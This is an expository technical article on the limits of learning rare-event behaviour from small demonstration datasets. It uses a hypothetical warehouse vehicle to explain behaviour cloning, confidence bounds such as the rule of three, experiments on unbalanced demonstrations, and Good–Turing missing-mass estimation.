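# Learning rare-event behaviour from small demonstration datasets: limits of sample size and the evidence for broad claims

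## Learning from demonstrations, and what a claim of generalisation asserts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a skill from recordings of people, or sometimes other machines, performing it. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) list its successes in autonomous helicopter flight, driving, robot control and computer games. Recording demonstrations takes skilled people's time, so datasets tend to be small, and a small dataset holds few examples of the rare situations where mistakes do the most harm. How much a machine can learn about those situations from such data, and how much anyone may then claim about its behaviour, are largely statistical questions.

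### Demonstrations, policies and behaviour cloning

A demonstration is one complete recorded performance of a task. The person performing it is the demonstrator, who usually gives many demonstrations. A learning algorithm uses the recordings to produce a policy, a rule that maps what the machine observes (camera images, its own speed) to what it does next (steer, brake). Researchers often write "expert" where this text uses "demonstrator", and they can mean more than one. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the expert as any number of proficient agents taken together, and it defines datasets as lists of situations and actions, without recording who supplied them. That omission is harmless when describing an algorithm, but it matters for other purposes.

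The example used throughout is invented. The managers of a warehouse want a driverless vehicle to carry pallets from the loading dock to the racks. Eight operators each drive the vehicle by hand for 50 runs, giving 400 demonstrations, while it logs its sensor readings and the operator's control inputs. In one run in 200, on average, a person steps into the vehicle's path and the operator has to brake. This is the rare event, a situation that occurs in a small share of runs and requires its own response.

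The simplest way to get a policy out of the 400 recordings is behaviour cloning, which *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) credits to a 1991 paper by Dean Pomerleau. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the procedure in four steps. Collect the demonstrations. Choose a type of model for the policy, for instance a neural network. Choose a loss function, a number that measures how far the model's actions lie from the demonstrator's. Then adjust the model until the loss over the dataset is as small as possible. In a common version the algorithm maximises

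(1/M) · Σ log π(aⱼ | oⱼ)

where M is the number of recorded moments, oⱼ is the observation at moment j, aⱼ is what the demonstrator did then, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o. In words, the algorithm looks for the policy that makes the demonstrators' own actions as probable as it can, on average over all recorded moments.

Rare events have little effect on the average loss. Suppose that each run lasts two minutes and the vehicle logs ten observations a second, so that the dataset has 480,000 recorded moments. If two runs each contain a person in the path for three seconds, those emergencies account for 60 moments, or one in 8,000. A policy that gave braking a probability of only one in a thousand at all 60 would add less than 0.001 to its average loss. For comparison, choosing between two actions by coin toss at every moment gives an average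 loss of 0.69. The policy could therefore be close to perfect by the measure the algorithm uses and still drive into people.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this is a general obstacle, because most of the data carry almost no information about the events that decide safety, so imitation may fail at those events. Training proceeds by small corrections that the algorithm estimates from the data. They calculate that if ordinary moments contribute only noise to the correction, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what the rare moments alone would give, where ρ is the share of rare moments. For the warehouse, that is a factor of 8,000. The calculation is idealised, since the vehicle does learn to drive from ordinary moments. It also assumes that corrections are about equally large at ordinary and rare moments, which Liu and Feng defend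 mainly for the start of training. Still, it seems hard to dispute that rarity increases the variance.

The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. A vehicle learning this way on the warehouse floor would have to drive at people to learn the consequences. Gammelli and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer demonstrations for robots that work close to humans, and add that it is hard to write down a reward without loopholes. They also say that with a good simulator, trial and error is safe and needs few resources, and may work better than demonstrations.

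Demonstrations are safe to collect because skilled operators avoid emergencies, but the better they are at this, the fewer emergencies the recordings contain. Behaviour cloning also assumes that the demonstrator's action is the right one, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states openly. An occasional clumsy turn hardly matters among thousands of ordinary corners, but if the recordings contain only two emergencies, one late reaction is half the evidence on how to brake for a person.

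### Demonstrations, demonstrators and rare events

The size of the warehouse dataset can be given as 400 demonstrations, 8 demonstrators or about 2 recorded rare events, and each number limits a different claim.

The 400 demonstrations are relevant to ordinary driving, that is, to how well the policy can follow the aisles and set down pallets in this building the way these operators do. For a simple task, 400 may be plenty.

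Any claim that the warehouse's vehicle drives the way competent operators do rests on a sample of 8 operators, however many runs each of them recorded. Every driver has habits, such as a speed for corners or a distance to keep from the racks, and 50 runs by one driver repeat the same habits. How much this clustering by driver shrinks the dataset is calculated later.

The recordings would contain two emergencies on average, but they may contain none or five. If they contain exactly two, they show at most two of the eight operators responding to a person who steps into the path. A claim about how operators in general respond would then rest on one or two people.

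Raising one count also doesn't necessarily raise the others. If each operator drives 100 runs instead of 50, the warehouse has 800 demonstrations and about 4 rare events, but still only 8 demonstrators. Recruiting 16 operators for 25 runs each would double the number of demonstrators and leave the other counts unchanged. Waiting for 50 rare events to occur would take about 10,000 runs, or 1,250 from each of the 8 operators.

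One in 200 may be too high. *WOD-E2E* (2025) reports that when the driverless-car company Waymo searched its driving logs for unusual and difficult situations, an automatic filter kept 0.1% of the data, and human reviewers cut that to 0.03%. The comparison is loose, because miles of road and warehouse runs are different units. Still, *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) reports that safety-critical interactions remain sparse across the field, even though driving logs have become very large.

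A similar confusion of counts occurs in robotics. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, 40 of which report results for objects not used in training. The evidence for such a claim depends mainly on how many new objects were tested, and repeated attempts with the same object add little. Abuelsamen calculates that estimating the success rate on new objects to within ten percentage points requires 93 objects. Half of the 40 papers used ten or fewer new objects.

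### What the policy can learn, and what anyone can know about it

The policy is learned from the 400 demonstrations, which are the training sample. To find out how good the policy is, the warehouse has to let it drive and score each trial as a success or a failure. These trials are test runs, and they form a separate sample.

The training sample limits what the policy can learn. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a setting in which every situation is treated as unrelated to every other. If no demonstration visited a situation, the learner has no information about what the demonstrator would have done there, so its action is arbitrary. A neural network will extrapolate from scenes that look similar and may well get it right, but the recordings contain nothing that would confirm it.

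The test sample limits what anyone can know about the resulting behaviour. Suppose an engineer fits the vehicle with a conventional laser scanner that halts it in front of any obstacle. The vehicle may then be excellent around people, whatever the training data contained, but the warehouse could not tell from a typical evaluation. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) note in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that robotics researchers commonly test a policy on fewer than 50 runs, and 50 runs in this warehouse would most likely include no person in the path. Conversely, ten thousand test runs, with about 50 such events among them, could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a policy is dangerous without making it any safer.

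The separation is easy to lose in practice. If engineers train twenty versions of the policy and keep the one with the best test score, the test runs have helped to select the policy, and its score overstates how well it performs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn about this kind of selection. They also insist that a test must use examples, kept out of training, of whatever the claim is about, so fresh trials in the same kitchen, with the same objects and camera, don't show how the policy performs in other kitchens. Likewise, tests on one warehouse's floor don't show how it performs in other warehouses.

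### The parts of a claim

A policy generalises if it performs well on cases outside its training data, but the term doesn't specify how far outside. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, call the measurement of generalisation in robotics "the Wild West" because each research group picks its own kind and its own test. They distinguish 22 kinds, sorted by whether a change affects what the robot sees, the instruction it receives or the action that would be right. In the warehouse, new paint on the racks changes only what the robot sees, while a person in the aisle also changes the right action. A policy can therefore cope with new paint without having learned to brake for a person. The list is built around a policy's inputs and outputs, and none of the 22 kinds is a change of demonstrator, so a policy could pass tests of all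 of them without answering the question about the eight operators.

A checkable claim must specify a population, a measure and a confidence level. The population is the set of runs the claim covers, defined by the people on the floor, the sites, the hazards and how often those hazards occur. The measure defines what counts as success. The confidence level is how often the procedure behind the claim gives a correct answer. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) expresses these mathematically as a probability distribution over environments, a metric, and an interval that contains the policy's true average score with a chosen probability.

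An ordinary series of test runs can support the claim, at 95% confidence, that "the vehicle succeeds on at least 95% of runs like these". The confidence level describes the reliability of the statistical method, not the vehicle's performance. The population is runs in this building under present conditions, and the measure is the share of pallets delivered without incident. The claim is true even of a vehicle that delivers every pallet but runs into every person who steps out, because that vehicle fails in one run in 200 and so succeeds on 99.5% of runs.

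"The vehicle handles emergencies safely" has almost nothing in common with the first claim, though it sounds like a modest addition to it. Its population is emergencies, so the denominator is the number of times someone stepped out, and the 199 quiet runs in every 200 are excluded. The term "emergencies" is undefined and could include a person on foot, a falling load or a failed brake. The claim has no measure, since "safely" could mean no contact or stopping with a metre to spare, and it has no confidence level. Gao, Gautam and colleagues ask that any claim about rare dangers include an exposure count, the number of times the danger arose in testing. For a policy that has done 50 ordinary test runs, that count is probably zero. A count of zero still supports a confidence bound, but a weaker one than most people expect.

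### Independent and identically distributed runs

Nearly every formula for drawing claims from runs assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Runs are identically distributed if they all come from the same source under the same conditions, so that each possible outcome has the same probability in every run. They are independent if the outcome of one run does not affect the outcome of another. Draws from a bag of marbles meet both conditions if you put each marble back and shake the bag before the next draw.

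Real runs fit this assumption less well. Vincent and colleagues give two ways in which testers break it without noticing: they may keep testing until they have seen enough successes and then stop, or they may test through the afternoon while the light fades. In the warehouse, the assumption can also fail if people step into the aisles mostly at the change of shift, or if everyone is careful for the rest of the day after a near miss. Fifty runs by one operator also resemble each other more than fifty runs by fifty operators would. And if the vehicle later works in another building, its runs there come from a different distribution, a change usually called distribution shift.

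Moments within a run are not independent. The vehicle sees nearly the same thing at each moment as it did a tenth of a second earlier, so the 480,000 recorded moments provide far fewer than 480,000 independent pieces of evidence. Gao, Gautam and colleagues count an episode of a thousand steps as one trial. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks in which a robot does several jobs in a row without a reset, applies the same rule to jobs, because each job depends on the state in which earlier ones left the factory. An analyst who treats the jobs as independent will understate the uncertainty.

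It is too late to do much about this for the 400 demonstrations, because the operators have already driven them, but the warehouse can still choose how to do the test runs. Vincent and colleagues recommend that, before the first run, testers write down the number of runs and the rule for picking starting conditions, and then keep to both.

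## What few or no rare events allow one to conclude

A person steps into the warehouse vehicle's path in one run in 200, so each run has a probability of 0.995 of passing without an emergency. If the runs are independent, these probabilities multiply. For an event that occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that n runs contain no example of it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 400, the chance of recording no emergencies, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about 13%. If many warehouses with the same hazard each recorded 400 demonstrations, roughly one in seven would have no emergency in its dataset. The chance of exactly one emergency is n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, because the event could occur in any of the n runs. Here that chance is 27%. So although the dataset contains two emergencies on average, there is a 41% chance that it contains at most one.

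The managers need 598 runs for a 95% chance of recording at least one emergency, since that is the number at which (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5%. A dataset of 2,000 runs contains ten emergencies on average, but 46% of such datasets contain fewer than ten. A 95% chance of at least ten takes about 3,140 runs, nearly eight times what the warehouse has.

All this assumes that emergencies occur independently. They might instead come in pairs, for example because a change of shift brings one person into the aisle during one run and another during the next. If the average is still two emergencies in 400 runs, the chance that a dataset of that size contains none rises from 13% to 37%.

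### From an empty record to a bound

In practice the managers don't know p, only what the recordings contain. Suppose that the 400 runs contain no emergency. A rate of 2% is hard to reconcile with that, since it would produce an empty record about once in 3,000 datasets. A rate of 0.5% would do so 13% of the time, so nobody can rule it out. The usual convention is to reject every rate at which an empty record has a probability below 5%. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper confidence bound:

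p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest. Above about 30 runs, the formula is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Runs without an event | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
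|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

If no events occur in 400 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is 0.75%, or about one run in 134. Seeing no events is therefore compatible with a hazard 1.5 times as common as the real one.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One of the papers had called the keyhole operation "the method of choice" for the appendix, which Eypasch and colleagues thought premature or even irresponsible based on a single series.

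A small sample can be enough to draw a conclusion when the rate is high. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside cisplatin and all keep their hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the treatment has brought the rate below 31%. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in 200 requires 460 runs without an event.

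If the record does contain events, the same reasoning leads to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines the upper bound for x events in n runs as the rate p_U at which x or fewer events would have a probability of exactly 5%:

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) · p_Uᵏ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs contain the event. With x = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a record with no events. For 400 runs, one emergency gives an upper bound of 1.18% and two give 1.57%. A two-sided 95% interval for two emergencies, with 2.5% in each tail, runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. So even if a warehouse's record contains exactly the expected number of emergencies, it is consistent with people stepping out anywhere from once in 1,650 runs to once in 56.

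Statisticians call the bound exact because it is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. Thulin notes that it is often right noticeably more than 95% of the time, and that this makes the interval wider. The warehouse is an extreme case because 400 runs can never give a bound below 0.75%, so the bound is always right if the true rate is 0.5%.

### Two misreadings of the bound

The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, especially when n is small. In drug safety, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours using the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug went on sale. The listed frequency can therefore be higher than the real one.

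Overestimating one danger may not be cautious, because it can make another look less likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows this with a case from Smith's family. A blood test for rare metabolic disorders had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. Treating that limit as the actual rate made false alarms look more common and the child's illness less likely. It gave a 1.8% probability that she was ill, while an estimate that also drew on what medical experts knew about the test gave 5.3%.

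The warehouse managers could make the same mistake when planning tests. If they assume that emergencies occur in 0.75% of runs, they will expect 15 in 2,000 test runs. If the true rate is 0.1%, they will see only about two and learn much less about the vehicle's braking than they planned.

The other misreading is to take the 95% in a 95% bound, which describes only the method, as the probability that the system is safe. Giving a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate was before the data came in. Winkler and colleagues recommend using one, but their calculations show that the result can depend heavily on which prior is chosen. For 167 patients without a reaction, priors that statisticians commonly regard as neutral give 95% limits from 1.8% down to almost zero. Years of accident reports from human-driven vehicles could justify a warehouse's prior,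 but without such reports the prior would be mostly a guess.

A bound computed from the demonstrations applies to how often people step out, but safety depends on how the vehicle responds when they do. Four hundred runs without an emergency suggest that people rarely step out in the aisles, but give the policy no example of braking for a person.

### Twenty hazards instead of one

Suppose the rare events, which occur in one run in 200, are of twenty equally common kinds rather than the single kind assumed so far, such as a person on foot, a falling load or a burst pipe. Each kind then occurs in one run in 4,000. The chance that 400 demonstrations include any particular kind is 9.5%, so on average the dataset includes about two of the twenty.

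It takes about 12,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one particular kind of emergency, and about 24,000, sixty times the present dataset, to have the same chance of seeing all twenty at least once. Seeing all twenty takes even more runs if some kinds are rarer than others. If people on foot account for half of all emergencies, each of the other nineteen kinds occurs, on average, in only one run in 7,600.

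Hazards can be pooled to bound their rates. If none occurs in 400 runs, the upper bound on their combined rate is 0.75%, which also applies to each hazard separately. But training examples can't be pooled in the same way, because a policy learns little from braking for a person about how to respond to a falling load. The calculation also assumes that somebody could list the twenty hazards in advance, so it leaves out any that nobody has thought of.

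An average score does not show how a policy handles rare events. A policy that fails in every emergency, and so has the 99.5% success rate mentioned earlier, has a 78% chance of a perfect score over 50 test runs. A policy that handles every hazard correctly but fumbles one pallet in a hundred succeeds in about 99% of runs, so engineers who choose by average score would pick the policy that fails in emergencies. Vincent and colleagues point out more generally that a policy can have an appealing average and an unacceptable tail of bad runs.

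### Experiments with unbalanced demonstrations

Having a few examples of a rare situation may not be enough either. In *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025) tested this with a simulated robot arm, keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. In one task, the arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced dataset had 21 demonstrations for each position, and each unbalanced dataset had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. In the other task, the arm either opened a drawer or moved a slider, with 15 demonstrations of each or a split of 10 and 20. They trained ten policies on each dataset. In all five comparisons, reducing the number of demonstrations of a behaviour lowered its success rate by a statistically significant amount.

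*Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten simulated tasks and a steeper imbalance. Its balanced dataset had 38 to 47 demonstrations per task, while the unbalanced one ranged from 46 for the most common task to 5 for the rarest. The study trained MiniVLA, a small neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements, and tested it 90 times on each task. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with the same network and numbers of demonstrations. The table gives each quantity for the balanced dataset first, then for the unbalanced one.

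| Tasks | Demonstrations per task | Success, Zhu and colleagues | Success, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three common tasks, mean | 46 → 31 | 74% → 54% | 69% → 60% |
| Seven rare tasks, mean | 42 → 9 | 43% → 15% | 52% → 33% |
| Commonest (bowl beside the plate) | 46 → 46 | 79% → 57% | 57% → 68% |
| Rarest (wine bottle on the rack) | 38 → 5 | 11% → 0% | 26% → 0% |

Both experiments found a larger drop on the rare tasks, which the average hides here too. The unbalanced policy of Zhu and colleagues succeeded in 26.5% of test runs when every task counted equally, but it would succeed in 42% if tasks came up in use as often as in the training data.

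The success rates for single tasks are much less reliable. Zhu and colleagues recorded no successes in 90 test runs of placing a bowl on top of a cabinet, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3.3%. Chen and colleagues recorded 37% on the same task. Chance in the test runs can't explain a gap that large, so the training or the test set-up must have differed.

The design also changes balance and size together, because the unbalanced dataset has only 154 demonstrations against 435. The most common task kept all 46 of its demonstrations but still fell from 79% to 57% in the first experiment, probably because it had benefited from the other tasks' demonstrations. In the repeat, however, it rose from 57% to 68%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that tasks can also interfere with each other. I would not draw strong conclusions from either change.

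### Why the rare tasks suffer

Parekh and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The loss that behaviour cloning minimises is a sum over behaviours, in which each behaviour's own average loss Lᵢ has a weight ρᵢ equal to its share of the data. For a policy with a single adjustable number θ, they prove that the best value is the weighted average

θ = Σ ρᵢ θᵢ

where θᵢ is the value that would suit behaviour i alone. A behaviour with 1% of the data therefore has 1% of the influence.

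That proof covers a policy too simple to act differently in different situations. A neural network that can tell the situations apart could fit each behaviour separately, and then the behaviours' weights would not matter at the optimum. Parekh and colleagues' weaker result for this case is that if training stops at a total loss L, the loss on behaviour i can be as high as L/ρᵢ. For the warehouse's emergencies, that limit is 8,000 times the total loss. So low weight allows failure on rare behaviours but does not make it inevitable.

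Zhu and colleagues divided the policy's failures into runs in which the arm never reached the object and runs in which it reached the object but failed afterwards. On the rare tasks, the risk of never reaching the object was four times as high after unbalanced training, while the risk of failing afterwards was 1.6 times as high. They conclude that scarce data mainly damages spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where the object is relative to the arm.

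The ratios overstate how clear this is. Approach failures rose from 13% to 44% of runs, while failures among the runs that had reached the object rose from 51% to 81%. Both rose by about 30 percentage points, and the first ratio is larger mainly because approach failures started from a lower rate. If the arm always reached the object and then succeeded as often as it does now, success on the rare tasks would rise only from 15% to about 20%. Approach failures contribute to the problem, but they seem to account for less than half of it.

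Chen and colleagues propose instead that an unsure policy falls back on whatever it has practised most. They placed two objects on either side of a container, trained policies with up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one object as for the other, and then asked for the rarer one. The greater the imbalance, the more often the arm set off towards the common object. Hiding the relevant part of the image strengthened this tendency, and swapping the objects' roles reversed its direction, so it wasn't a built-in preference for one side. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of imbalance from that of scarcity, because they varied the ratio by removing demonstrations of the rarer task. Still, the experiment suggests that an unsure policy in the warehouse would keep driving, because that is the action it has practised most.

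The warehouse is harder than these benchmarks in one respect. The robot arm receives a written instruction naming the rare task, but the vehicle is not told when a run is an emergency. The closest test is another experiment by Chen and colleagues, which changed only the surrounding objects and kept the task and instruction the same. Success generally declined as the surroundings became rarer in the training data.

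### Whether rebalancing helps

An obvious remedy is *upsampling*, which means showing the learning algorithm the rare demonstrations more often. This raises a rare behaviour's share of the data without adding any information about it. Parekh and colleagues repeated the scarce demonstrations until all behaviours had equal shares, and report that in four of five cases the policy did about as well as one trained on a truly balanced dataset. If so, the low share was the main cause of the poor performance. However, in the caption of their chart they describe the comparison policy as the one trained on unbalanced data. If the caption is correct, upsampling achieved almost nothing in those four cases. In the fifth case, picking up the block on the right, where a switch often gets in the way, upsampling made the policy worse. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the policy learned the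 few repeated examples too literally.

Zhu and colleagues found no real benefit from sampling tasks more evenly. They drew each task with a probability proportional to n_j^q, where n_j is its number of demonstrations and a smaller q evens out the tasks. At q = 0.25, the most common task came up only 1.7 times as often as the rarest, instead of 9 times. Average success rose from 26.5% to 27.1%, but it fell to 25.1% at two milder settings. These averages cover all ten tasks, so losses on the common tasks could have cancelled out a gain on the rare ones.

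More elaborate schemes, such as Re-Mix, adjust the weights during training. Re-Mix gives more weight to any kind of data that the policy fits badly compared with a reference policy. When Parekh and colleagues applied it to the dataset with few slider demonstrations, performance improved a great deal on the slider task but got worse on the drawer task. When they applied it to a mix of 60 good demonstrations of the block task and 30 clumsy ones, it raised the weight of the clumsy ones from 33% to 53%, and the policy did worse than with no reweighting. Their own method, which first determines how well each kind of data can be fitted at best, cut that weight to 6% and improved the policy. This is a serious difficulty for the warehouse, because an algorithm that relies on rarity and poor fit may not distinguish an emergency stop from a driving error.

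Rebalancing probably works best when the rare tasks are rare only relative to the others in the dataset. *FineART* (2026), a robot dataset with 151 tasks, uses the same kind of sampling as Zhu and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.5, but its smallest tasks have a few dozen demonstrations each. *Reshaping Action Error Distributions for Reliable Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for a modified training loss, which helped under moderate imbalance but lost its effect when some tasks had only a few demonstrations. The warehouse has about two emergencies to repeat. If it faces twenty kinds of hazard, about eighteen of them have no demonstrations to reweight.

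## Situations that no demonstration covers

The bounds above apply to hazards named in advance. The vehicle will also encounter situations that nobody listed and that none of the 400 demonstrations contains. Statisticians call the total probability of situations that don't occur in a dataset its *missing mass*. If the missing mass is 3%, about three in a hundred future runs will contain a situation that no demonstration covers.

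To count the kinds of situation, suppose an engineer watches all 400 recordings and labels each run by the most unusual situation in it, such as a routine delivery, a blocked aisle, a spilled load or a person stepping out. Each run is then one draw from a list of kinds, and nobody knows how many kinds there are or how likely each one is.

The rule of three cannot bound the probability of an unrecorded kind of situation, because it requires an event that someone fixed before looking at the data. The recordings themselves determine which kinds are unrecorded, so the 400 runs would contain none of them in any warehouse. The rule's upper bound of 0.75% for zero events in 400 runs therefore does not apply. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, study the general problem of using one sample both to select an event and to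 estimate its probability.

### How large the missing mass can be

A kind of situation with probability p is absent from n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and if it is absent it adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore a sum over all kinds:

E[M] = Σ p · (1 − p)ⁿ

Common kinds add almost nothing, because the recordings almost certainly include them. Extremely rare kinds add little because they have little probability to add. The largest contribution comes from a kind with p = 1/(n + 1), which one would expect to see about once, and it is just under 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. With 400 runs that is 0.092%. If there are S kinds in total, then

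E[M] ≤ S/(en)

With 100 kinds of run and 400 runs observed, the expected missing mass, which is the chance that the next run is of a kind not yet seen, is at most 9.2%. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) proves this bound and shows that it can't be improved much when there are more runs than kinds. The worst case in the paper is rather like the mix of runs in a warehouse, with one common kind and many equally rare ones. If routine deliveries made up 75% of runs and each of 99 other kinds occurred in one run in 401, the expected missing mass would be 9.1%. If all 100 kinds were equally common, it would be 1.8%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 3,700 runs.

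But the managers don't know S, and without a limit on the number of kinds there is no general bound. Berend and Kontorovich show that the expected missing mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate, depending on the distribution.

A small missing mass can also include most emergencies. The twenty equally common hazards considered earlier add only 0.45 percentage points to the expected missing mass, but only 0.5% of runs contain an emergency, so nine tenths of emergencies are expected to involve a hazard that no demonstration covers.

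### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass from the sample alone while working on the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of kinds seen exactly once:

M̂ = N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of such kinds. If the engineer finds 12 kinds that each occur in a single run, the estimate is 12/400, or 3%. The calculation needs neither the number of kinds nor their probabilities.

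According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. One modern explanation starts by removing a single run from the dataset and checking whether its kind appears among the other 399. If it doesn't, that run would have surprised anyone who had only the other 399. This happens exactly when the kind occurs once in the full dataset. Repeating this for each of the 400 runs gives 12 surprises, a rate of 3%. On average, this rate equals the missing mass of a dataset with 399 runs, and using 399 runs instead of 400 changes that average by at most 1/n, or 0.25 percentage points.

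Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on the expected numbers of kinds seen once, twice, three times and so on. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the number seen once. Using all of the numbers nearly removes the bias, but the estimate then varies too much to be practical. They used a search algorithm to find a compromise, and the resulting estimators had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

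The same counting works when only dangerous situations are counted. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, apply it to electricity grids, where operators may have to search more than 100,000 possible faults for the few that could bring down the system, with only minutes to run simulations. Their algorithm estimates how likely each of several sources of candidate faults is to produce a dangerous one not yet found. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and draws from the source with the highest total. This is easier than the warehouse problem because choosing a source mainly requires ranking them.

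Suppose that the warehouse recorded two emergencies, one with a person and one with a falling load. Each kind occurs once, so the estimated missing mass of emergencies is 2/400, or 0.5%. This equals the recorded rate of emergencies, which suggests that nearly every future emergency will be of a new kind. Two events are weak evidence for that, but they also don't support the view that future emergencies will mostly be of the kinds already recorded.

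### How accurate the estimate is at 400 runs

Chang and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval for the missing mass:

N₁/n ± 1.96 · √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the engineer finds four of these, the interval runs from 0.8% to 5.2%. In their simulations, a method that switches to a different formula when the counts are very small generally did well. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) also reports that the Good–Turing estimate closely tracked the true missing mass in simulations with 100 kinds. But the interval rests on an approximation that can fail, so the 95% has no guarantee behind it.

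Guaranteed bounds exist, but they are far too wide for 400 runs. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, quote one that McAllester and Schapire published in 2000. With probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution, the estimate is off by no more than

2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n) · (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ))

For n = 400 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3.03, or 303 percentage points. Since the missing mass always lies between 0 and 100%, the bound is uninformative. Chang and colleagues note that it stays above 100 points until the sample is well above 5,000. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) gives a different guarantee, 1/n + √(3/(nδ)), which comes to 39 points. The managers could then say with 95% confidence only that the missing mass is below 42%.

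Most of this width comes from requiring the bound to hold with high probability for every possible distribution. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh show that in large samples the typical (root-mean-square) error under the worst distribution is about √(0.618/n), or 3.9 points for 400 runs. Their formula gives about 1.1 points for counts like the warehouse's. So 3% is a reasonable estimate, but it isn't enough for a safety case that needs a guarantee.

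### Why no estimator works for every distribution

The errors so far are in percentage points, but safety usually depends on relative error. If the true missing mass is 0.01%, an estimate of 0.25% is off by less than a quarter of a point but is 25 times the true value. Underestimates are more dangerous, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero whenever no kind occurs exactly once. With 400 runs, the estimate is always a multiple of 0.25%, so it can't distinguish a warehouse where something new happens once in 1,000 runs from one where it happens once in 100,000.

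In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove that no estimator can learn the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, to within a small relative error for every distribution. For any estimator, there is a distribution and a sequence of ever larger sample sizes at which the probability of failure stays above a fixed positive level.

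The proof starts from a list of kinds whose probabilities halve: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits every kind after the first into a pair, giving one member a quarter of the kind's probability and the other three quarters. Two distributions can agree on all the earlier pairs but differ in which member of a certain pair is more probable. If a sample contains every earlier kind, one member of this pair and nothing rarer, the same data can occur under both distributions, so any estimator must return the same number for both.

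The missing mass differs between the two distributions, though. The unseen member has three quarters of the pair's probability under one distribution and one quarter under the other, and all the rarer kinds together have as much probability as the pair. The missing mass is therefore 1.75 times the pair's probability in one case and 1.25 times in the other, so no single estimate is within a sixth of both values. For a sample of 416 runs, one of the sizes in the proof, the two values are about 1.4% and 1.0%.

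More data resolve the ambiguity for this pair, but the same ambiguity then arises for a rarer pair. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the confusing sample has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000 at every stage. They choose the unfavourable option from each pair to build a single distribution on which the estimator fails repeatedly. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that large errors are common. The failure probability it establishes is only about 1 in 10,000, though Mossel and Ohannessian did not seriously try to find a higher one.

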